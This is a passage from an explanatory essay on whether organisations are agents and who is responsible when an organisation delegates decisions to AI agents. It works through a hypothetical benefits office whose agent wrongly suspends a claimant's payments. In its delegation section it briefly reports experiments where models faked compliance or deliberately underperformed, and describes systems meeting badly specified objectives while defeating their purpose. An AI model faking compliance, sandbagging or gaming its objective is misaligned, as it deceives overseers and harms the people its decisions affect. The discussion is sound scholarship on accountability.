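# Organisations as Agents and the Ethics of Delegating Decisions to AI Agents

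## Organisations, AI agents and the meanings of responsibility

Ministries, banks and hospitals make decisions, sign contracts and pay damages, and courts and parliaments hold them to account. An organisation here means a structured body with roles and procedures for reaching decisions. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a body itself acts, or whether saying so is only shorthand for what the people inside it do. The disagreement matters in practice now that organisations hand some of their decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and taking actions without a person directing each step.

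In a hypothetical case, a benefits office within a ministry buys an AI agent from a software supplier. Each month the agent checks 10,000 claims against payroll and address records. It writes to claimants whose records do not match, reads their replies, and suspends payment if a reply does not settle the matter or none arrives within fourteen days. A caseworker sees a daily list of suspensions and can reverse any of them. One claimant, a part-time cleaner, receives a single payment of back wages. The agent treats it as a rise in her monthly pay, writes to her old address, gets no reply and suspends her payments. She was entitled to the full benefit, and without it she falls behind with her rent.

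The minister says the office runs its own operations. The office's director says the caseworker had the name on her list and let it through. The caseworker says she relied on the software. The supplier says the software worked as the office had configured it, with a deadline the office chose.

### What it takes to be an agent

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being a minimal agent. A minimal agent has states that represent how the world is. It also has goals, or states that encode how it would like the world to be. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by its picture of the world. List's example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

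An agent in this sense need not be conscious or human. A dog qualifies, and the software in the benefits office plausibly does too, since it represents each claimant's income, has the goal of stopping payments made in error, and sends letters and suspends claims accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether something is an agent by seeing whether treating it as if it had beliefs and goals lets you predict what it does. For Dennett, being an agent consists in passing this test. List treats passing as good evidence that the three conditions hold, and he allows that some systems with little autonomy may be better seen as advanced tools.

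Moral agency requires more than pursuing goals. A moral agent can judge its choices by moral reasons and respond to those judgements, whereas a dog pursues goals but cannot be moved by moral reasons. Whether software could be a moral agent is disputed. List sees no barrier in principle to an electronic moral agent, though he held that the systems that existed when he wrote fell short. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. An AI agent's ability to write a decent paragraph on fairness to claimants does not settle the dispute, because the question is what role, if any, moral reasons play in what the agent then does.

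### From fixed rules to AI agents

An office can automate its checks without an AI agent. It can use a fixed rule, such as suspending every claim where recorded income passes a threshold. Somebody wrote that rule, anyone with access can read it, and the same input always gives the same result. The rule might well have suspended the cleaner's claim too, but her adviser could have identified the line responsible. The office can instead use a risk score, which is a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a claim contains an error. The score changes nothing until a person or a rule acts on it. A chatbot produces text in answer to a question and then stops.

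The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, contrasts AI agents with that last kind of tool. Earlier systems waited for a prompt, whereas AI agents plan, decide and act across a series of steps with little supervision. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, compares the many definitions in use in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as inputs and contexts change. The summary reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated AI agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods, with minimal human supervision. The questions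 about responsibility arise for both AI agents and agentic AI. If the benefits office ran one agent to read payroll data, another to write letters and a third to coordinate them, it would have agentic AI in this sense.

"A degree of autonomy" is a loose phrase that a supplier could apply to a fixed workflow with a friendly name. It is more useful to ask who or what picks the next step. *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 OECD paper by a working group of government officials, describes agentic systems as ones where a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. That fits the cleaner's case fairly well, since somebody decided that payments made in error should stop and somebody chose fourteen days, but nobody decided that she should lose her money.

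The agent did not produce that result alone either. The OECD calls agentic AI socio-technical, and a socio-technical system is all the people, rules, software and organisations that together produce an outcome. Here it includes a payroll file, an old address, a deadline and the caseworker's other work that afternoon.

### What people deny when they deny responsibility

The minister, the director, the caseworker and the supplier may be denying responsibility in different senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and Porter and colleagues build on his list.

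The loosest sense of responsibility is causal. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the result. In the cleaner's case, the set contains the back payment, the agent's reading of it, the old address, the deadline and the caseworker's failure to step in. If any one of these had been missing, the rest would not have been enough. So the AI agent is a cause of the harm, but so is the payroll clerk, whom nobody would blame for correctly entering the back payment.

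Duty concerns what someone has to see to in the future. Porter and colleagues divide it into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and hold that an AI system can have only tasks. They also say that a duty should suit the person who has it, meaning that it is clear, fits the context, is something she can carry out and does not clash with her other duties. If the caseworker has ten minutes to go through twenty names, the office has given her a duty she cannot perform. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI systems, lists further failures: nobody assigns the duty, two people receive the same one, or nobody tells the person concerned. The benefits office, for example, could easily have never given anyone the duty of checking that addresses are current.

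Porter and colleagues hold that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she caused it, could in practice have done otherwise, and was in a position to foresee what would follow. She must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care that people can expect from one another. If the caseworker's screen showed only that no reply had come, and gave no hint that the letter had gone to the wrong house, she may well not be to blame, because she could not have foreseen the outcome. A director who knew that letters often came back undelivered, and kept the deadline anyway, would be more open to blame. Even so, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, a pattern that Porter and colleagues report from driving, defence and healthcare.

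Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it does not always fall on whoever is to blame. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the cleaner would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss fell within the scope of the duty. But an employer can also be vicariously liable, meaning that it must pay for an employee's wrong even if its directors did everything properly. The supplier may have been careless, but its contract is with the office. Contractual duties seldom extend to outsiders, so the cleaner would need some other ground to sue it.

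Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition of liability. *What's my role?* allows an exception for vicarious responsibility, which a party can bear without having contributed to the harm. Porter and colleagues also leave out public law, the law that governs public bodies, and this omission matters more for a benefits office. The cleaner's quickest legal route is probably to appeal against the suspension, which she can win without proving that anyone was careless.

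### Accountability to a forum

Accountability is the hardest of these terms to define. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. Scholars of public administration usually mean something else by accountability, and Mark Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is narrow enough to apply.

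Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face good or bad consequences as a result. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a superior.

The relationship runs through three stages. Suppose a parliamentary committee takes up the cleaner's case.

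1. Informing. The ministry tells the committee how many claims the agent checked, how many suspensions turned out to be wrong, and why the deadline was fourteen days.
2. Questioning. The committee asks whether anyone tested the agent on people with irregular wages, and why nobody checked the addresses.
3. Judging. The committee accepts the account or condemns the policy, and it may call for the minister to resign.

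Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because, without it, being held to account would be no different from volunteering information. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. An ombudsman may have no power to punish anyone, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings and press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. Consequences can also be remedies rather than punishments. Cranefield and Oren collect several from earlier work, including redress, compensation and guarantees that the error will not recur. The cleaner would presumably start with redress, which here means her payments.

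The definition also excludes some related practices. Publishing the agent's error rate on the office's website is transparency, which is useful to a forum but does not itself require anyone to answer questions. Consulting claimants' groups before the purchase is participation. The minister's power to have the agent switched off is control, a wider notion because it can be exercised without anyone explaining anything.

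A forum must also decide whom to call to account. This is difficult because so many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that it need not search for individuals. It can call the top official to answer for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks morally appropriate only in special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution, which he finds morally the most adequate. If the forum calls the top official, the minister is accountable for the cleaner's suspension despite never having heard of her, and perhaps without deserving any blame.

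The AI agent fits awkwardly here. Its logs can supply facts for the first stage, but Bovens's actors are individuals and organisations. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give and demand accounts themselves, but they offer a research agenda and some initial solutions. The office could certainly take away the agent's powers, but it is much less clear whether that would be a consequence for the agent in anything like the way that losing office is for a minister.

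### Delegation and what it takes for granted

In Bovens's description of parliamentary systems, voters give power to representatives, who give most of it to ministers, who pass much of theirs to civil servants. Each group that receives power must account to the group that gave it. The benefits office has extended this chain of delegation by giving decisions to an AI agent.

To delegate is to give another party the power to decide or act on one's behalf within stated limits, while remaining answerable for having done so. The party that gives the power is the principal. Lawyers call the party that receives it the agent, meaning someone who acts for another. But in the minimal sense of the word, an agent only has to have goals and act, so calling the recipient the "delegate" avoids confusion.

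The principal gives the delegate a mandate, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines as a revocable record of what the delegate may do for the principal, fixed by goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints. A human caseworker's mandate might let her suspend housing payments until the end of the year and require her to refer doubtful cases to her superiors. The law adds duties that no mandate spells out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists those of a human delegate: to put the principal's interests first, stay within the authority given, avoid damaging the principal's enterprise, pass on what she learns, and keep the principal's property separate from her own. The law also protects third parties affected by the delegate's actions, such as the cleaner in the benefits case, who never agreed to deal with software.

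Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, finds that computing and law both recognise the problem of incomplete instructions and both have ways of keeping a delegate's actions in line with what the principal wants. Computing has paid much less attention to loyalty and the position of third parties. So an office that gives a caseworker's job to an AI agent cannot assume that the agent will have every quality the office took for granted in the caseworker.

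It assumed, first, that she would understand what the office meant. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* places one of the first possible failures here, when a system turns the mandate into internal goals that may differ from the principal's and that the principal cannot directly observe. "Stop payments made in error" and "stop payments where records disagree" give the same result on most claims, but they gave different results for the cleaner.

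It also assumed that she would balk at a bad instruction. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that safety training and system instructions set this zone in current AI systems, which comply with whatever does not trigger a hard violation. A human caseworker holding an envelope stamped "return to sender" might well pause before stopping someone's money. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to recognise such moments and query the instruction or ask for a human check. They worry most about chains in which one AI agent delegates to another and each passes on a small misunderstanding.

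A third assumption concerns motive. Human delegates have their own interests, which is why principals worry about them, but also why pay and the threat of dismissal work. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models faked compliance or deliberately underperformed. Their more ordinary concern is that a system can satisfy a badly specified objective while defeating its purpose. For example, the cleaner's silence would have helped an agent meet its objective if the supplier had tuned it to maximise savings. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement are unlikely to work well on systems that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

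Revoking a mandate looks easier when the agent is software, because the office can switch it off in an afternoon with no notice period. But revocation only stops further acts under the mandate. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter limits where nobody can undo the effects. A suspension of payments is only partly reversible, because the office can restore the payments but cannot undo an eviction that the suspension caused.

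Tomašev and colleagues describe good delegation as involving a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability to the delegate, whether human or AI. Porter and colleagues reject any talk of transferring moral duties or moral responsibility to an AI system, and warn that people can use such talk to shed their own. The first description raises little difficulty for human delegates, since a caseworker can take on duties and answer for them. Applied to the AI agent, it assumes that the agent can do the same, which is in dispute. The office has clearly given the agent tasks and the power to carry them out. Whether it has given the agent anything more depends on two disputes.

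List holds that a suitably organised body is an agent in its own right, distinct from its members, and that software can be an agent too. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents, but think this agency ultimately reduces to that of the people in them. If they are right, blaming the benefits office means blaming some of the people in it.

The other dispute is about who should answer for what happened. Perhaps everybody in the cleaner's case took reasonable care, the AI agent is not the kind of thing that can be blamed, and some of the blame that a human official would have deserved falls on no one. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Or perhaps somebody always fell short earlier, in choosing the deadline or in putting the agent there at all. Settling the first dispute would not settle this one. List thinks that AI systems can be agents, but where they cannot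 bear responsibility themselves, he would still consider making their owners or operators pay for the harm they do, without proof of fault.

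## The view that organisations are agents in their own right

Some philosophers think an organisation can act in its own right. They call such an organisation a group agent, and think it can deserve blame in addition to the blame its members deserve. On this view, when the cleaner complains that the benefits office stopped her money, her complaint is literally true, and not only a convenient phrase for what the director, the caseworker and the others did.

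### How people's acts become the organisation's acts

The philosopher Peter French gave this view its modern form in a 1979 article and his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. He started from ordinary accusations, such as a newspaper columnist's attack on Gulf Oil over the energy crisis, and asked what it means to accuse the company itself. He argued that someone is accountable for an event only if their intentional act caused it. A company itself is therefore accountable only if it acts intentionally and its acts are more than those of particular people or groups within it.

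French located such acts in what he called the corporate internal decision structure. It contains an organisation chart, which sets out the posts and levels and who decides what. It also contains rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, normally because it passed through the right posts and fits company policy.

Suppose an analyst in the benefits office proposed the fourteen-day deadline, a lawyer cleared it and the director signed it. The analyst hoped for promotion, the lawyer wanted to be finished with the file, and the director was worried about his budget. But the proposal went through the right posts and served a written policy of stopping payments made in error. According to French, it is therefore also true that the office adopted the deadline to stop payments made in error. This description would be false if the director had merely told one caseworker over lunch to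 give people a fortnight.

French also distinguished organisations from crowds. A crowd is just the people in it, whereas a company can replace its whole staff and remain the same company. Critics replied that the difference is one of degree, since some crowds are partly organised.

### The argument from explanation

A sceptic could accept French's account of the structure and still think the office's "reasons" are only entries in a file. List argues that organisations really have aims and beliefs, because we cannot explain what they do without assuming that they have them.

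1. To make sense of how certain organised collectives behave, we have to ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are agents.

The premise about explanation needs support from the social sciences. List points to economists, who model a firm as a single rational actor, and to scholars of international relations, who modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does.

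But these examples show only that such models are useful, not that we need them, as the premise requires. Economists also explain firms by the contracts and incentives of the people inside them. If such explanations always worked as well as these models, the premise would be false. A defender can point to staff turnover. If a ministry keeps cutting overpayments under four ministers and two reorganisations, each minister's motives will explain each year's decisions but not why the pattern continued. That reply seems strong for long-lived bodies with stable policies, and weaker for a small office that does whatever its current head wants.

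The premise about what is real depends on what List calls the naturalistic ontological attitude, the principle that we should let our best scientific theories guide us on what exists. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity, so we are justified in thinking that gravity is real. Anyone who regards theories as mere instruments for prediction will reject the principle, but they will then have to treat gravity as just a useful device for prediction too. The justification is provisional because there can be special reasons to doubt a theory, and some critics think an organisation's lack of consciousness is one.

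The argument also does not apply to every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing about them. Strikers cooperate, as do villagers who build something together, but List thinks that the agents in these cases are still the individuals. An organisation can be an agent even if its members disagree. The benefits office could be full of people who hate the deadline and still be an agent, as long as explaining its overall behaviour requires treating it as one.

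### Why an organisation cannot just follow its majority

A problem known as the discursive dilemma shows that an organisation's views cannot always be whatever most of its members think. Talk of the organisation's own view is therefore not always shorthand for a count of what its members think.

Suppose a panel of three decides on penalties for benefit claimants. Its rules require a penalty if the office overpaid the claimant and she was at fault, and forbid one otherwise. The members vote as follows.

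| | Did the office overpay her? | Was she at fault? | Should she pay a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the rule correctly. But if the panel adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the office overpaid the claimant, that she was at fault, and that she should not pay a penalty. Its own rule forbids that combination. The panel has to send her a decision with reasons and treat the next claimant the same way, so it cannot leave the contradiction in place.

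The panel could vote only on the two grounds and apply the rule to the results. The claimant would then pay a penalty that two of the three members think she should not pay. Or it could vote only on the penalty, and she would pay nothing. But the panel could not then tell her which ground had failed, because each had majority support. Either way, the panel stays consistent by overriding or ignoring what a majority thinks about something.

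In 2002 List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. They assumed a procedure that

- copes with any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent;
- gives every member's judgements equal weight;
- settles each question by looking only at the members' answers to that question, and does so in the same way for every question;
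- answers every question, and never contradicts itself.

No procedure meets all these requirements when the questions include two claims and their combination, as they do here with "overpaid", "at fault" and "overpaid and at fault".

The proof is short for a panel of three. Since all members count equally and the procedure looks at one question at a time, the panel's answer can depend only on the number of yes votes. Two yes votes must produce the opposite answer to one yes vote, because two votes for "the office overpaid her" leave one vote for "the office did not overpay her", and the panel has to accept exactly one of these claims. If the panel accepts claims with two yes votes and rejects claims with one, it gets the contradiction in the table. If it instead accepts claims with one yes vote and rejects claims with two, it denies that the office overpaid her, denies that she was at fault,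 and still penalises her.

An organisation that wants to avoid contradiction must therefore give up one of the requirements. It could rely on its members' views being consistent with each other, but it cannot guarantee that they will be. It could let the chair decide everything, but then the panel's view is just the chair's. It could leave some questions open, but that does little to help a claimant who is waiting for a decision. In practice, many bodies stop treating each question separately and instead decide the grounds and derive the result from them.

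A body that works like this can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose the rule also requires the office to have warned the claimant, which makes three grounds, and each member rejects a different one. Two members still accept each ground, so the panel imposes the penalty, although all three think it should not.

The theorem defeats one argument against group agents, that a group's view on a question must reduce to its members' views on that question. It does not prove that the panel is an agent, because a spreadsheet that combined the three sets of answers would face the same constraint, and nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent. The members' views still determine what the panel thinks, but only when taken together across all the questions. This is compatible with *Group agency and social ontology*, in which List describes group agency as having "individualistic"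 foundations. He and Pettit do not claim that an organisation could be independent of the people in it.

### The shortfall in blame

If a panel can impose a penalty that every member thought wrong, it may be unfair to blame the members fully for it. Pettit's best-known example of such a shortfall in blame is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had very poor safety procedures, and one commentator described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Despite long legal proceedings, the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

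List explains how a shortfall like this can arise. Members share responsibility for what their organisation does only if they knowingly and willingly carried out its decisions, authorised them, or designed the way it works. In a badly run ferry company, a sailor might follow the routine he was taught, a manager might inherit that routine, and a director might never ask about it. Each has done something wrong, but perhaps nothing very grave. One person who ran the whole ferry service that carelessly would deserve severe blame, and the lesser faults of the sailor, the manager and the director may not add up to as much.

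List proposes holding the company itself responsible as well, and sanctioning it through its assets or its permission to operate. He contrasts the sinking with a natural disaster, where there may also be nobody to blame. Unlike a storm, the company can act, and the harm on the ferry came from the way it pursued its business.

The *Herald* is better evidence of a gap in the law than of a gap in morality. The courts did not treat the company as a responsible agent, so they could not address the failings of the organisation as a whole. This does not show that the combined moral blame of the individuals was too small, since several managers may have been seriously culpable and gone unpunished. The case for a moral shortfall depends on a judgement about how much blame the deaths called for, and List says only that individual responsibility may "intuitively" fall short.

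### What makes an organisation fit to be held responsible

Even a real shortfall would not show that the company can fill it. A hurricane may cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and as List points out, this does not make the hurricane responsible. He sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which he adapts from his work with Pettit:

- Moral agency: the entity can judge its choices morally and respond accordingly.
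- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control required for choosing between its options.

Many organisations have ethics committees and compliance departments that can judge a policy to be wrong and get it changed. If the benefits office has something similar, it has a good claim to moral agency. Its knowledge may be divided, with boxes of returned letters in the post room, figures on suspensions with the policy team, and no single person who has seen both. That probably does not excuse the office, because it could easily have brought the two together. The office had control over the deadline if it chose the fourteen days itself, since it could have chosen thirty, but not if a statute fixed the number.

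Pettit calls an organisation that meets the moral condition "conversable". One can challenge it with reasons and get reasons in reply, as with an adult but not with a hurricane or a dog. Suppose the cleaner's adviser writes that fourteen days is unfair to people who move often. If the office is conversable, it can respond to her argument by defending the deadline or changing it.

One might object that the people who read the letter are the ones who respond to reasons, and that the office has this ability only through them. List replies that it does not matter how an organisation achieves conversability, provided that it responds to reasons at the level of the organisation. This reply is fair, but it means that conversability depends heavily on internal procedures. If a sympathetic clerk cannot get the deadline onto anyone's agenda, the office is not conversable, even though the clerk is.

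In *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that a collective agent is also a moral agent if its procedures allow members to put moral reasons forward and it has the minimal resources to deliberate on them. She gives the example of a committee whose constitution bars it from considering anything outside its remit, so members can raise a moral concern but the committee cannot act on it. She compares a collective that shuts out moral reasons altogether to a psychopath, who is rational but amoral. Her standard is low because it requires only that a collective be able to consider moral reasons, not that it do so well. An office that discusses every complaint and wrongly rejects them all is still a moral agent, so it can be to blame for those rejections.

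Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, consider organisational agency from the perspective of people who complain to organisations. In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, suffered serious injuries when officers forcibly removed him from a United Airlines flight. Morrison and colleagues are struck most by the anger people felt when the airline tried to blame him. They had made a moral complaint to the company and expected a proper answer.

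Morrison and colleagues propose that a company is a moral agent only if outsiders can feel resentment or indignation towards it and can start a dialogue by expressing these feelings to it. The company must also be able to recognise others' authority to make claims on it. A complaints inbox that sends everybody the same acknowledgement would not be enough. They leave open whether any company meets these conditions. They propose them partly because the older debate has stalled. Supporters of corporate moral agency think that combining people's decisions through formal procedures creates a new moral agent, opponents think that only the individual decisions matter morally, and neither side is likely to persuade the other.

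### Ministries and states

Most of this work began with companies, but Collins applies it to states. She argues that people form a collective agent if three conditions hold. First, each member is committed, perhaps only tacitly, to abide by the results of a shared decision-making procedure. Second, the procedure depends on what members contribute but works differently from the way any of them decides alone. Third, members carry out the decisions through acts that we can properly attribute to the group.

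She thinks the United Kingdom meets these conditions. Its cabinet and parliament can settle on a position that many citizens, or in theory all of them, reject. A biology teacher who does not believe in evolution may still teach it because the state has put it in the curriculum. The lesson is the teacher's act, but explaining it requires mentioning the state's decision. Committed anarchists are not members in this sense, because they do not accept the procedure, though they may still have claims on the state.

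A ministry passes the same test. A caseworker who applies the fourteen-day deadline despite thinking it too short is in the same position as the biology teacher. The ministry can be an agent even though it belongs to a larger one. Collins describes "nested" agency, in which the US State Department is part of the United States, which is part of the UN Security Council, which is part of the UN. Whether to blame the ministry or the state for the deadline depends largely on whose procedure produced it. If parliament wrote the fourteen days into law, most of the blame belongs to the state.

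An agent may also lack the means to do what it ought to do. Erskine (2001), in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents*, argues that institutions can have duties if they can deliberate and act, but that their circumstances must also allow them to fulfil the particular duty. She contrasts states that can govern with "quasi-states", which are sovereign only in name. According to Collins, Erskine considers denying that quasi-states are moral agents but decides against it. So a weak state can remain a moral agent even though one can reasonably expect it to meet fewer duties. Something similar holds for a ministry if parliament orders it to verify every claimant's address but gives it no money to do so.

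Blaming a public body also raises the problem of how to punish it. An article from the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, discusses Erskine's later work and how anyone can punish a state without also punishing citizens who do not deserve it. The problem is at least as serious for a benefits ministry. Taxpayers would pay for a large fine, and the ministry might recover the money by cutting services to people like the cleaner. Ordering the ministry to repay claimants or change the deadline looks more promising.

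Courts can make such orders without deciding whether the ministry is a moral agent. *Moral Agents and Legal Persons* (Fleming, 2017) distinguishes an agential theory of state responsibility from a functional one. The agential theory holds states responsible because they are moral agents much like human beings, while the functional theory treats them as legal persons that act through individuals. A judgment against the ministry is therefore weak evidence for group agency, since the functional theory explains it just as well.

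### A service that several bodies run

Many public services are run by several organisations rather than one. Suppose in the cleaner's case the tax authority supplies the payroll records, the local council supplies the addresses, a contractor prints and posts the letters, the software supplier runs the system that suspends payments, and the ministry pays for it all. People would still call this "the benefits service", and the cleaner might well feel that the service had wronged her.

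Each of these bodies has its own decision structure, but the service as a whole may have none. The printing contract commits the contractor to post letters on agreed terms, not to carry out whatever "the service" decides next. If letters take six days to print and deliver, a claimant has eight days to reply instead of fourteen, and quite possibly nobody considered whether eight days was enough. On French's account, there is then no chart or policy by which anyone could recognise the eight days as the service's decision. On List's account, the bodies look more like the cooperating villagers than a firm.

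Collins similarly argues that "the international community" is not an agent at all, and objects to a 1999 UN report on the fall of Srebrenica that assigned it a share of responsibility. In her view, the Security Council and the UN Secretariat are candidates for blame because they have procedures for making decisions. An official who tells the cleaner that "the system let you down" may also be blaming something that is not an agent, and so understating the ministry's responsibility.

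A service made up of several organisations can still be an agent. Collins holds that some intergovernmental bodies are moral agents, although their members are states. She distinguishes cases where such a body only provides a place for states to coordinate from cases where it makes the decision itself, sometimes against a member's wishes. The same distinction can be applied to the benefits service. Suppose a joint board ordered the contractor to post letters within a day, and the contractor objected. If the contractor would still have to comply, and the board can make decisions like this across the service, there is a good case that the service acts as a unit.

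The question will not settle every case. Under Collins's permissive test, five friends on a beach who talk until they agree on lunch, with none able to overrule another, count as an agent. So a monthly meeting at which officials and contractors reach a consensus about backlogs might be one too, though only for the few matters it discusses. List and Pettit look for more formal ways of combining members' views and would probably exclude it. French's critics have a point here, because real services range from a loose bundle of contracts to something close to a single organisation.

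Where there is no shared procedure, only the component organisations act. The service also cannot have a duty to turn itself into an agent. Collins argues that if becoming an agent is an action, a group must already be an agent to perform it, and if it is not an action, the group cannot be responsible for failing to do it. But other agents can have a duty to turn the service into an agent. The ministry chose to divide the work and wrote the contracts, so it is the obvious body to blame if nobody was in a position to notice the missing six days.

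The ministry deserves that blame only if it fell short. Suppose the ministry, the council, the tax authority and the contractors each took reasonable care, and the harm came from a combination that none of them could have foreseen. Treating organisations as agents can make up a shortfall of blame inside a ferry company, because the company itself can be held responsible. But when several organisations have no common procedure, there is no further agent to blame, so the shortfall remains.

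## The view that only people can act and be blamed

Individualists hold that only people act and only people can deserve blame, so even in the ferry company there is no further agent to blame besides the people in it. On their view, some people in the benefits office did things that together stopped the cleaner's money, and "the office stopped it" is a convenient way for her to complain before she knows who those people were.

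Individualists can accept List's point that social scientists explain a ministry best by treating it as a single agent, and still deny that anything except a human being has moral duties. List's argument from explanation is about whether such agents exist, and it takes further argument to show that they can be blamed.

### Intentions that are only "as if"

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an agent is morally responsible only for acts that it originates by moving a body it directly controls. A company has no such body. When a ferry company sends a ship to sea, an officer gives the order and sailors cast off the ropes, so the responsibility is theirs.

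Pettit's reply, which Jacobsen sets out in a 2018 thesis on his theory, starts from a more general version of the argument:

1. Individual members carry out everything that a group does.
2. The members control what they do.
3. A group and its members cannot both control the same act.
4. So the group does not control anything.

Pettit rejects the third step. Suppose someone seals a flask of water and heats it until it bursts. One molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature ensured that some molecule would. He thinks an organisation can control its members' acts in a similar way, by arranging its procedures so that one member does a task and another steps in if the first fails. The members are then responsible for carrying out the act, since they could have refused, and the organisation is responsible as the source of the act.

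The flask example shows that two things at different levels can both explain one event. But a higher-level thing can explain an event without being responsible for it, as the temperature does here. Pettit therefore still needs to show that an organisation has intentions and can judge them.

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, denies that companies have any moral responsibility. He argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does, and that the intentions people ascribe to companies are only "as if" intentions. Sometimes the speaker is describing how a thing behaves. A gardener who says that the ivy is trying to reach the light means that it grows as if it were trying. Sometimes the speaker is telling people to treat a thing as if it had an intention. "The office intends to stop payments made in error" could describe a pattern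 in the office's decisions, or it could tell new staff what to aim at. In Velasquez's view, nothing in the office has this intention in either case, in the way that the analyst intends to get promoted.

List could answer that botanists can explain ivy without ascribing aims to it, whereas on his argument nobody can fully explain a ministry that way. This reply works only if an intention is whatever plays the right part in explaining behaviour. Velasquez thinks real intentions need more, so he and List disagree about minds as much as about organisations.

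Velasquez also says that a central argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the elementary mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A pile of sand can weigh a tonne although no grain does. The pile is therefore not the same thing as any one grain, but it may still be nothing more than all the grains together. Similarly, a panel may impose a penalty that every member opposes. This shows that the decision is not any one member's, but it does not show that a further agent made it.

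That is a good objection to anyone who infers a separate agent merely from a difference between the whole and its parts. List and Pettit have more evidence than that difference, because a working panel, unlike a pile of sand, notices contradictions in its decisions and corrects them.

David Rönnegard, another critic, thinks a simpler argument is enough. A moral agent must be autonomous, and he argues that a company cannot form autonomous intentions or perform autonomous actions, so he calls corporate moral agency a fallacy. Pettit thinks groups can be autonomous, but he means that a group's judgement on a question can differ from its members' judgements. The panel is autonomous in that sense but presumably not in Rönnegard's, since its members adopted the rule that produced the penalty and only they can apply it. Rönnegard does not conclude that companies should escape the law, since lawmakers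 can make a company pay its victims without supposing that it deserves blame.

### People acting in assigned roles

Individualists, who hold that organisations do not act, must explain what happens when a ministry signs a contract. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, describes a common arrangement in which what one person or group does counts, under the right conditions, as another's act. For example, an organisation makes an announcement when its spokesperson speaks, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it.

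For Ludwig, the conditions consist of roles that people assign and accept. Similarly, moving a piece of wood counts as checkmate only because the chess players accept the rules. The director's signature counts as the office's adoption of the fourteen-day deadline because staff, ministers and courts accept that whoever holds his post can adopt deadlines. "The office adopted the deadline" is then true, and only people, their roles and what they accept have to exist to make it true. An individualist can even keep French's organisation chart and his rules for recognising a corporate decision, and read them as the conditions under which one person's act counts as the organisation's.

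A realist about group agents can point out that a proxy usually acts for somebody. A lawyer acts for a client who hired her and could have filed the papers himself. If the ministry is not an agent, it is unclear whom the director signs for. An individualist can say that he signs for the citizens, who gave him his power through parliament and the minister. This seems right for a policy that voters wanted, but more strained when combining several votes produces a decision that no citizen, minister or panel member supports. The individualist then has to say that people agreed in advance to treat such results as settled, which is plausible, though it means the decision expresses nobody's judgement.

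### Which people make up the agent

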